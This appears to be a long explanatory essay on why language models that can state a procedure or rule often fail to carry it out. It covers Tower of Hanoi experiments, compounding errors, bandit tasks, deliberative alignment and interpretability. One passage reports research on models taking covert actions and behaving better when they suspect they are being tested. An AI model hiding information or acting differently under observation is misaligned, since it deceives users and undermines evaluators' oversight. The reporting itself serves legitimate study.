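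The sentences about workers are prose, like the explanations, so the model wasn't just separating words from symbols. But they state a finished result, as the equations do. And even a model that used its explanations to calculate would probably represent different kinds of text differently. A better test would disable whatever the model uses to explain multiplication and check whether the model can still multiply.

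Zhang has evidence that one small model represents explanations and results differently, but it is still a conjecture that separate pathways cause the model's mistakes. The conjecture is more speculative for models that write out their reasoning, which Zhang expects to have similar limits but didn't test. When such a model writes down a procedure before using it, the procedure becomes part of its input and can influence the calculation.

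### The Tower of Hanoi

A puzzle with a short solution procedure and a long solution is a good way to separate stating from doing. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One procedure works for any number of disks:

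1. Move all the disks except the largest to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other disks on top of it.

The first and third steps are smaller versions of the same puzzle, so the player applies the same procedure to each. If n − 1 disks take M moves, n disks take 2M + 1. One disk takes one move, so three take 7, ten take 1,023, and n take 2ⁿ − 1. Someone can learn the procedure in a minute, but to carry it out, she has to keep track of which step of which smaller puzzle she has reached.

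In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to models trained to reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could not run programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero with a few more. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

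The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same point. Critics suggested that the models already knew the algorithm for such a famous puzzle, so supplying it would add nothing. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides. Supplying the algorithm made no meaningful difference there either. The researchers found this surprising because following a solution should take much less work than finding one.

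### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the experiment had measured limits on output length. If each move takes about 10 tokens, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. But the limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models chose to stop early. In one example posted online, a model broke off a long list of moves, writing that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

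Some failures may have happened this way, but Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. A model cutting its output short to save space would stop or summarise, not make an illegal move.

Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and point out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

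Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Lawsen takes this to show that the models could reason well once they no longer had to list every move. But such a program is essentially the three-step procedure written in code, and the computer that runs it makes the 32,767 moves. Writing it is also a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times. The result is good evidence that the models could state the procedure precisely, which makes their failure to carry it out more striking.

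Whether the program counts as a solution depends on whether the goal is to test the model or to get the disks moved. Shojaee and colleagues compare offering the program to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what the student can do. But someone who needs the disks moved can treat the model and the computer as one system, which has what the task requires.

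### How small errors add up

A model may also fail a long puzzle because it occasionally slips, even though it understands every step. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. The chance that it gets n steps right in a row is then

P(n) = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of making no errors falls to one half after 69 steps, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69. With ten disks, the puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so a model needs a per-move accuracy of 0.5 to the power 1/1,023, or about 99.93 per cent, to have an even chance of solving it.

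| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% | Accuracy per move needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% | 99.46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% | 99.93% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost none | 2% | 66% | 99.98% |

A model that gets 99 per cent of its moves right therefore seems to understand the puzzle with five disks but not with eight, although its error rate is the same. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of finishing without a mistake drops steeply.

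But a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results very well. If a model typically makes its first mistake around move 40, it gets about 98.3 per cent of its moves right. At that rate, it would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 58 per cent of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also went wrong within 50 moves with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 with ten. With a constant rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles. The models seem to have made more errors per move when the stack was larger, either because more disks are harder to track or because the models had stopped following the procedure.

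River Crossing fits even worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced only about four valid crossings, so its error rate must have been far higher than on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. It also had to find the solution itself, so it may have failed at planning rather than at carrying out a plan.

Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish slips from misunderstanding:

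| Test | What we would expect from slips | What we would expect from misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the same puzzle again | It goes wrong in different places | It goes wrong in the same places |
| Ask for one move from a position halfway through | It is nearly always right | It is often wrong in certain kinds of position |
| Take the most common answer from many attempts at one step | The errors mostly disappear | The wrong answer wins |
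| Use a short puzzle with an unfamiliar rule | It does well | It does badly or falls back on a familiar rule |

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. Shojaee and colleagues switched this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, but it still failed with eight disks and did slightly worse than before. So randomness wasn't the main problem. This doesn't rule out slips, because a model may also misread a position or lose its place without any randomness.

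### Adding numbers for a long time

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates execution from planning by using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns values between −99 and 99 to a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, it gets a word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 17, "chair" is −42 and "river" is 8, the correct totals are 17, −25 and −17.

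All but the smallest models tested got the first total right almost every time. When they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting every total right through 15 turns. It didn't lack knowledge or a plan, since the researchers had supplied both. The models were also much more accurate when they only looked up values or only added than when they had to do both.

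The simple formula was too optimistic because accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because the text kept getting longer. To test whether the models' own mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled record with more errors. People, by contrast, usually get better at a task as they repeat it.

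Written reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes and let models carry out far more steps in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps. With it, DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would need to get about 99.97 per cent of steps right to have an even chance of reaching 2,100. That accuracy would also be enough for the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but adding numbers is a different task, so we can't infer that GPT-5 would have solved the puzzle.

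These results make it risky to conclude that a model doesn't understand a procedure just because it fails to carry it out on a long problem. They give some support to Zhang's view that stating a procedure and executing it are separate abilities, but not to the idea that the models' design makes reliable execution impossible.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that they had used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. A program kept track of the disks between requests, so the model didn't have to.

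Under the rule, every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, wrapping round from the last peg to the first. Each move in between is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The rule produces the same moves as the three-step procedure, but someone following it doesn't have to remember which smaller puzzle they are working on.

For each move, the researchers also collected answers from the model until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often contained mistakes. If each answer is right with probability p, the errors are independent, and all the wrong answers happen to agree, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

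1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

With p at 99 per cent and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 34 per cent. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99 per cent. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

Voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. If the model had misunderstood how the rule applied to a certain type of position, the wrong move would have won the vote whenever that type came up. The perfect result is therefore strong evidence that its errors on single moves were slips. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle on its own, because people broke up the task, chose a convenient rule and wrote the program that kept track of the disks.

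The Hanoi experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how many moves the newest models could make unaided. Researchers have given newer models other kinds of procedures to follow.

### Following a rule and reasoning with it

A model may be able to run a procedure forwards but not answer other questions about it. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that handles proposed changes to a piece of software. If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, the change moves to a review stage. From there, the next step is always the same, regardless of the test results or the reviewer's decision. A model can show that it follows these rules by working out what happens each day. To identify which inputs made a difference, it also has to consider what would have happened if they had been different.

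DeepSeek-R1 got 96 per cent of steps right when it ran such systems forwards, but only 32 per cent when it had to identify the necessary inputs, even though the prompt included the complete rules and the exact test of necessity. In more than 94 per cent of their errors on the second task, models listed inputs that weren't needed.

Holzer and colleagues conclude that the models simulate without understanding causes. But slips could explain part of the gap. To check whether an input in a ten-step sequence was needed, a model may have to run the sequence again with that input changed. A model that gets each step right 96 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 66 per cent of the time, and a mistake in the second run could easily make an irrelevant input look necessary. Three small models did improve at the task after fine-tuning on examples, so the gap isn't permanent in such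 models.

### Physics with a different law

An unfamiliar law is a good test of whether a model applies the rules it is given or falls back on those it learned in training. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three imaginary worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

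The models worked in four stages, each in a new session:

1. Find rules that explain a set of everyday observations.
2. Restate those rules so that someone else could use them.
3. Use the restated rules to predict what will happen in new situations.
4. Look back over the earlier work for errors.

A run passed if its first three stages were right. In the first two worlds, it also had to meet a separate standard for the structure of the answers. Six of 15 runs passed with F = mv, six of 15 with Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in Decay World. A run could fail because the model had found the wrong rules, so these figures don't measure how often a model misapplied a rule it had stated correctly.

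In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got the size wrong because they had reverted to ordinary physics. Suppose, for example, that the law is F = mv and someone pushes a cart from rest with the same force for twice as long. In ordinary mechanics, ignoring friction, the cart goes four times as far. Under F = mv, it moves at a constant speed while the push lasts, so it goes only twice as far. A model that answers "four times" is right that the cart goes further but has used the wrong law.

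A model can evidently write down a new rule and still calculate with an old one. This kind of error is systematic, because it pulls the answer towards a particular law. It resembles the mistakes of physicists who drew curved paths when rushed, except that the physicists relied on intuition and the models on the textbook.

The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In every world, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the runs that already contained one. This would be a serious problem in a long task, where one uncorrected error can spoil everything that follows. There were few runs, and other language models did most of the grading, more reliably in some worlds than in others. When the graders disagreed too often, a person had to decide.

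### A procedure that helps only the larger model

If a stated procedure doesn't help a model, the procedure may be vague or the model may be unable to carry it out. One way to find out which is to give the same instructions to two models. In *From Execution to Capability*, Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026) did this with 80 scientific computing problems. They compared the successful and failed programs of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts). They then had another model write general procedures for avoiding Qwen's mistakes, such as checking array shapes and passing results correctly from one step to the next.

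Qwen3.5-9B solved seven of the 80 problems with or without the procedures in its prompt, even though they came from its own mistakes. The larger Qwen3.6-27B solved 17 with them and 12 without, so they must have contained something useful. The researchers suggest that the smaller model couldn't identify when an instruction applied or turn it into code for a particular problem.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A difference of five problems is small, and on one subset of the problems the procedures lowered the larger model's score on individual steps. The two models differ in training as well as size. Nobody asked either model to restate the procedures, so the smaller one may have failed to understand them as well as to carry them out.

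Dong, Zhao and Xu then had the larger model use the procedures to write complete programs, and fine-tuned the smaller model on those programs. The fine-tuned model solved 16 problems without any procedures in the prompt. A copy fine-tuned on programs the larger model had written without the procedures solved 11. Most of this difference came from problems the researchers had used while developing the method. On the 30 problems they had set aside, the first model solved three and the second solved two.

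### Tasks that require looking

Code can't replace every operation that a procedure needs. To follow a rope through a tangle, a person moves her eyes along it and looks back when she loses her place. Anyone can state that method, but it only works for someone who can see where the rope goes.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 17 kinds of visual task, with five examples of each. The tasks included following ropes, tracing mazes, counting regions and finding small differences between pictures. In the main test, the models could reason in writing but not use tools or run code. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 examples, or 10.6 per cent, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent and took about half a minute per example. When GPT-5.5 had no picture and little chance to reason, it still got two right, presumably by guessing.

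Extra reasoning helped little. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, at nearly a hundred times the cost. On three tasks that required listing the points or regions along a path in order, the models usually went wrong in the first or second step, and none ever got a whole path right. They seem to lack an operation that the method depends on, like the novice who can't whisk, rather than to build up small errors gradually.

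The researchers scored only the final answers and never asked the models to describe how to trace a rope or compare two shapes. GPT-5.5 can probably describe these methods, but the study doesn't show that it can. The low scores are therefore evidence that the models perform poorly on visual tasks, but not direct evidence that they can describe a method they fail to carry out.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run their own programs to analyse the pictures:

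| Model | Without tools | With its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |

Programs helped most when a model could turn the task into a measurement, such as cutting out a shape and comparing it with others. They helped much less with paths, where GPT-5.5 solved one of 25 examples and Claude Fable 5 solved ten. Newer models have come out since the study, so these scores may be out of date.

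A program for the Tower of Hanoi starts with the exact positions of the disks, but a program that analyses a photograph first has to extract similar information from the image, and shadows and textures can cause errors. In one maze, a model's program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route straight through it on the picture. The mistake was easy to see, but the model looked at the picture and accepted the route.

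## Does a model that states the right action take it, and can training close the gap?

A model that can't trace a rope through a tangle may lack an operation the method depends on, but models also fail when the action is trivial. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose one of several coloured buttons by naming its colour. The model usually worked out which button was best and then chose a different one.

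The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states the right action and how often it takes that action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a model that writes a correct program for a problem and then fails to follow it, as happened with the Tower of Hanoi. The paper recommends having a computer run the program, which works only if someone can write the right behaviour as a program. Nobody can do that for honesty or tact, so it matters whether training can make a model act on what it states.

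### Choosing among buttons

Schmied and colleagues used a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons whose average rewards she doesn't know, and sees only the reward from the button she presses. Rewards are partly random, so one bad result doesn't prove that a button is bad. She has to divide her turns between buttons that have given high rewards and buttons she knows little about.

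A standard solution, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score and picks the highest. In the researchers' worked examples, the score for a button that the player has pressed n times is

score = average payoff so far + √(1/n)

A button with an average of 0.6 after four presses scores 1.1, while one with an average of 0.4 after a single press scores 1.4. The rule picks the second button because the player knows less about it. An untried button gets an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

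The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and then press a button. It played 64 games of 50 turns each. Its calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent, it made what the researchers call the greedy choice, which is the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64 per cent.)

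Under these definitions, the greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some button is untried. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model working out that it should try a new button and then going back to a familiar one. In ordinary games with ten buttons, it tried only about six or seven in 50 turns. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB algorithm, so it could make good use of the payoffs once it had seen them.

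When one button appeared very often in the record of earlier turns, the smallest model in the study, with two billion parameters, chose it 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the model does this because it was trained on text, where continuing a pattern is usually a good prediction. Sinha and colleagues gave a similar explanation for models that made more errors after seeing a record full of errors.

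### What reinforcement learning changed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Schmied and colleagues trained the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma2 models this way. Each model wrote its reasoning and pressed a button, then received the payoff as its reward. It lost 5 points if its answer didn't name a valid button.

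After 30,000 updates, both models scored closer to the best possible play. The smaller one also tried 12 per cent more of the buttons and relied less on whichever button it had seen most often. A bonus of 1 point for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Similar training raised its average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

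The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. This is plausible, but they measured the gap in the largest model and trained the two smaller ones. The trained models may have played better because their reasoning improved, because they followed it more often, or both. When the smallest model was instead trained to imitate games played by the UCB algorithm, it performed about as well as the algorithm. This held even when the training examples contained only button presses, so the model evidently didn't need to state any reasoning to acquire the skill.

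*PaperGuide* (2026) measured the gap directly on a task where models chose among three buttons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on 13.7 per cent of turns and chose the right button on 41.6 per cent of those. For a model of the same size trained to read scientific papers, the figures were 16.5 and 50.3 per cent. Both models were very poor at the reasoning, since random guesses would pick the right button a third of the time. An improvement on the few turns when they reasoned correctly is therefore weak evidence about models that usually do.

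Written reasoning seems to help when a model has to decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) used tasks that always required a tool. It measured the share of cases in which a model correctly judged that it needed the tool but didn't call it, minus the share in which it wrongly judged that it didn't need the tool but called it anyway. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B trained to answer directly, and 2.0 points for a version trained to reason first. Although a difference near zero could also mean that the two kinds of mismatch were equally common, the drop from 42.6 is large enough to take seriously.

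### When the action takes calculation

Acting on a business strategy, unlike pressing a button, may require difficult calculations. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, gave models problems based on Harold Hotelling's 1929 account of how competing shops choose their locations and prices. For example, two cafés might serve the same district, with each customer going to the one where the price plus the trouble of walking is lower. Each owner therefore has to anticipate what the other will charge.

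Suppose the cafés stand at opposite ends of a street, and a rival charges $2 more per drink than you do. In the textbook model, the difference in prices is a third of the difference in costs, so the rival's costs must be $6 higher per drink. A student might correctly say that the rival has higher costs but put the difference at $2. She would know the right principle but couldn't yet apply it to the numbers.

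Singh tested GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons first. On three questions that required inferring something hidden from market data, another model judged separately whether they had identified the right principle and whether they had carried it out. In one condition, the models had to state the principles, make predictions from them and only then decide. Converted from percentages, the results were as follows:

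| Model and condition | Right principle | Right execution | Singh's figure for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain question | 8 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three phases | 9 of 27 | 1 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 10 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| GPT-5-mini, three phases | 7 of 27 | 7 of 27 | 4 of 27 |

GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle about 30 per cent of the time and almost never carried it out. Singh says that working in three phases fully closed the gap for GPT-5-mini, because the model then got the principle and the execution right equally often. But the gap figures make sense only if they count answers with the right principle and the wrong execution. If so, four such answers remained, and four others had the right execution without the right principle. The two rates also became equal partly because the model identified the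 right principle less often than before. With 27 answers in each condition, a change of two or three could easily be due to chance.

### Naming a problem without solving it

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) studied larger and newer models in a longer task. Each model managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Demand could surge, a port could become congested or a supplier could start to fail, but the model received only noisy signs of these problems, such as ships waiting longer for a berth. Every week it had to place an order and explain it in writing. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

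To score the models, the researchers compared their costs with those of two programs. One reordered up to a fixed level and ignored all the signs. The other saw the same signs as the model and used them to estimate what was going wrong and choose an order, though it also knew the true probabilities of each event, which the model didn't. The score is

skill = (cost of the fixed rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the fixed rule − cost of the better program)

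In one simulation, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the better program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the fixed rule, the model saved $562 and the better program saved $2,169, so the model's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means that the model would have saved money by ignoring the signs.

| Model | Problems it named | Average skill | Ran out of stock in weeks when it named a real problem | Ran out in weeks when it missed one |
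|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |

All four models usually named a problem in the week it began, yet two of them did worse than the fixed rule. They also ran out of stock more often when they had named the problem. This doesn't mean that noticing a problem caused the shortages. Deb and Krishnan point out that the worst weeks are both the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through, and that a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier.

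The models also made opposite mistakes. During a long period of port congestion, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped ordering by sea because it already had 104 units in transit, even though those units were held up by the congestion it had identified. It ran out of stock for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by paying for air freight and piling up orders, and was still paying for them after the canal reopened.

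Deb and Krishnan use the term "knowing-doing gap" too broadly when they apply it to both mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that ordering more would add to "an already oversized pipeline" and then ordered nothing, so it did what it had said it should do. Its mistake was to misjudge how to respond to the congestion. GPT-5.4 comes closer to a real gap, since it named spikes in freight prices but in 87 per cent of the simulations with such a spike never used the free option to lock in a rate. But naming a price spike isn't the same as stating that one should lock in the rate. Each model also went through each simulation only once, so results for single simulations are unreliable.

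### Unable to apply a rule, or able and doing something else

A model that states a rule and then breaks it may be unable to apply the rule, or it may be able to but act differently because its training or the rest of its prompt makes another action more likely. If it can't apply the rule, it needs to learn the missing operation or use a tool that performs it. Otherwise, the fix is to change when the model uses the operation.

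The best evidence that a model can apply a rule is that it does so under other conditions. Gemma2 27B pressed untried buttons on some turns and played well once it had tried them all, so it could act on its calculations. GPT-4.1-mini applied the right principle in one of 135 answers, and none of the four ways of structuring its reasoning helped, which suggests, as Singh also concludes, that it couldn't do the calculations.

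Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network, and Deb and Krishnan describe some from *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026). Simple measurements of the network's internal state could reveal both whether the model judged that it needed a tool and whether it would call one, but the two signals diverged in the later layers. This fits the idea that the model judged correctly but failed to act on that judgement. However, researchers can sometimes read information from a network that the network doesn't use, so the finding is suggestive at best.

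### Professed values and chosen actions

Rules of conduct are often easy to carry out. A model that can write one polite refusal can write another, so if it states a rule and then breaks it, the cause is less likely to be a lack of ability. It may still have failed to notice that the rule applied.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models profess with the actions they choose. It used 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. In each setting, models stated whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as equality or social power. In a separate task, they chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. One action that expressed social power was deciding which health care provider the family would visit and making everyone comply. In the setting of health in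 Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power but then chose the action that expressed it.

GPT-4o-mini had the best overall match, scoring 0.56 out of 1, and GPT-3.5-turbo had the worst, at 0.18. These scores make the mismatch look larger than it was because they are F1 scores with disagreement coded as 1, which leaves out every case in which a model endorsed a value and chose the matching action. GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its stated view in only 15.5 per cent of the 7,392 cases.

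Some of the contradictions may also come from faults in the test. A language model wrote the actions, and when people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90, they judged 12 per cent of them incorrect. Choosing between two sentences is also closer to making another statement than to acting. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a more demanding method, requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. Comparing such choices with the same models' stated preferences would better test whether they act on what they say.

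In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models write advice for people facing dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model first rated which of ten broad values its advice should encourage. In separate tasks, it wrote the advice either directly or after four steps of reasoning. Another model then identified the values in the advice.

When the models reasoned before answering, the match between their ratings and their advice fell in three of the four. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.45 to 0.42, on a scale where random labels would score about 0.30. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Rakshit and colleagues call it pseudo-deliberation when a model's reasoning mentions values that its answer doesn't follow. But they count a value as neutral if the advice doesn't mention it. A model whose ratings favor both security and creativity therefore scores lower if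 it gives a short answer about security alone, even though that answer doesn't conflict with creativity.

### Training a model to reason about written rules

The models in that study reasoned because the prompt told them to. Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall written rules and reason about them before it answers. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in December 2024:

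1. The developers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety rules. The model reasons about how the rules apply and writes an answer.
2. Another model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. They remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune a model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers.
4. They use reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the rules.

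Since the prompts in the third step don't contain the rules, the model has to learn what the rules say to reproduce the reasoning. OpenAI reported that its o1 models, which it trained in this way, resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. The second result matters because a model could avoid harmful answers by refusing everything. The o1 models also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from reasoning about rules.

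In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported using the method to teach models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. Both models had avoided covert actions in most tests before the training, so it probably made them use an existing ability much more consistently rather than giving them a new one.

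But after the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they acted covertly less often when they thought so. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. The figures also don't measure how far the training closed a gap between knowing and doing, because they don't include how often the models could state the rule in the cases where they broke it.

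### Can a description alone give a skill?

Deliberative alignment uses many examples of a model reasoning about its rules. It would be simpler to train a model only on a description of what it should do. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this with seven invented chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned models on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions". They then gave the models a question addressed to Pangolin, with no instruction about which language to use.

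The models began to behave as the descriptions said, and larger models did so more often. But this worked only when the training data described each chatbot in many different ways, with 300 versions of each description in one experiment. Like the cook who could already make a roux, the models could already write German, so they only had to connect the chatbot's name with that skill.

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of learning new sequences of steps. They wrote short programs with made-up names that turned one whole number into another. For example, a program called Zibble might double any number above 10 and add 3 to any other. A model would read the code during training and later have to work out, without seeing the code again, that Zibble turns 14 into 28.

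Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw the code of 100 programs along with 30 worked runs of each. In the second, it saw the code of another 100 programs without any worked runs. Qwen3-14B then gave the right answer for 37 per cent of runs of the second set of programs. Before training it had scored zero, as expected, since the programs were invented. Either stage alone gave little or no improvement.

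Training on code alone was therefore not enough, because the model first had to learn from other programs how code relates to what happens when it runs. After that, training on a new program's code helped as much as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. This resembles knowledge compilation in people, though the underlying processes may be quite different.

When the stages were reversed, so that a model read all the programs first and saw worked runs of some of them later, it also became better at running the others. Reinforcement learning worked better than imitation in this second stage, because models trained by imitation began by memorising the worked runs.

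The skill was still limited. Models ran a program more reliably when they had the code in the prompt and when they could write out intermediate steps. Code also worked better than a description of the same program in ordinary English, though the difference was smaller for larger models. GPT-4o had some success running two separately learned programs in succession without written reasoning, but the smaller models failed.

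Descriptions can also correct what a model learns from unbalanced practice. Cook and colleagues tested this with ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Online examples mostly use a shift of 13, so a model that learns from them may do badly with other shifts. GPT-4o did better across different shifts after learning from the cipher's code than after learning from examples concentrated on a few shifts. It did best with both, perhaps because the code showed the rule common to every shift and the examples showed how to carry out the steps.

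Researchers have also begun to use descriptions of conduct much earlier in training. In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding invented documents about well-behaved systems reduced the models' rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened this effect but didn't remove it. The models were choosing between described actions, though, so the result doesn't yet show that such documents change what a model does over a long task.

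## Can a system be skilled without a correct account of what it does?

A model can learn a skill without learning to describe it correctly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in school: it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when the researchers traced the calculation inside the network, they found that the model had used a different method.

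### Two routes to 95

The network made a rough calculation and an exact one side by side:

1. On the rough route, it treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrived at a sum near 92.
2. On the exact route, it picked up that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and looked up that such a sum ends in 5.
3. It combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

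Neither route is enough by itself, since 85 and 105 also end in 5, and the rough route can't tell 92 from 95. Together they give the right answer as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. The estimate also does the job of the carried 1, because the tens digits alone make only 80. (This is a simplification. A fuller diagram has a third route of middling precision, and each route makes the answers that fit it more likely.)

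The network also uses the lookup for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. The same lookup became active when the model had to supply the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

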